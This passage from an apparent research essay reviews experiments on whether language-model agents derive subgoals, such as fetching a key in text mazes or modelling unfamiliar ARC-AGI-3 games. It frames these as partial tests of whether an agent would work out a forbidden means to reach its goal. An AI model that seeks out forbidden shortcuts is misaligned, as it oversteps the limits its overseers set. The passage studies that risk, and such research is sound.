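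Current models could probably follow such rules. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models that had to work out several successive states of a game did only slightly worse when the game's terms had meaningless names. A positive result would show that an agent can derive a forbidden means, but training may still have taught it the general habit of looking for one. It would also not show that an agent derived the shortcut in a familiar office task, where memory can help.

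Nobody appears to have run this test in full, but two experiments contain parts of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like the robot's locked door. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through small mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so its behaviour depended mostly on whether the key was useful.

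Even in mazes without a door, 75% of the model's inefficient moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The same model therefore showed signs of both a derived subgoal and a remembered one. But keys are among the most familiar subgoals, the instructions explained what they do, and nothing in the mazes was forbidden.

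In the other experiment, *Schema* (2026), an agent plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules it has to discover by playing. It writes its guesses about the rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. It scored 99.2% on a measure of how efficiently it acts, compared with 58.7% for the same base model in an ordinary programming set-up. An agent can therefore build a model of an unfamiliar environment and use it to find plans. The games did not include a forbidden means that would have helped the agent win.
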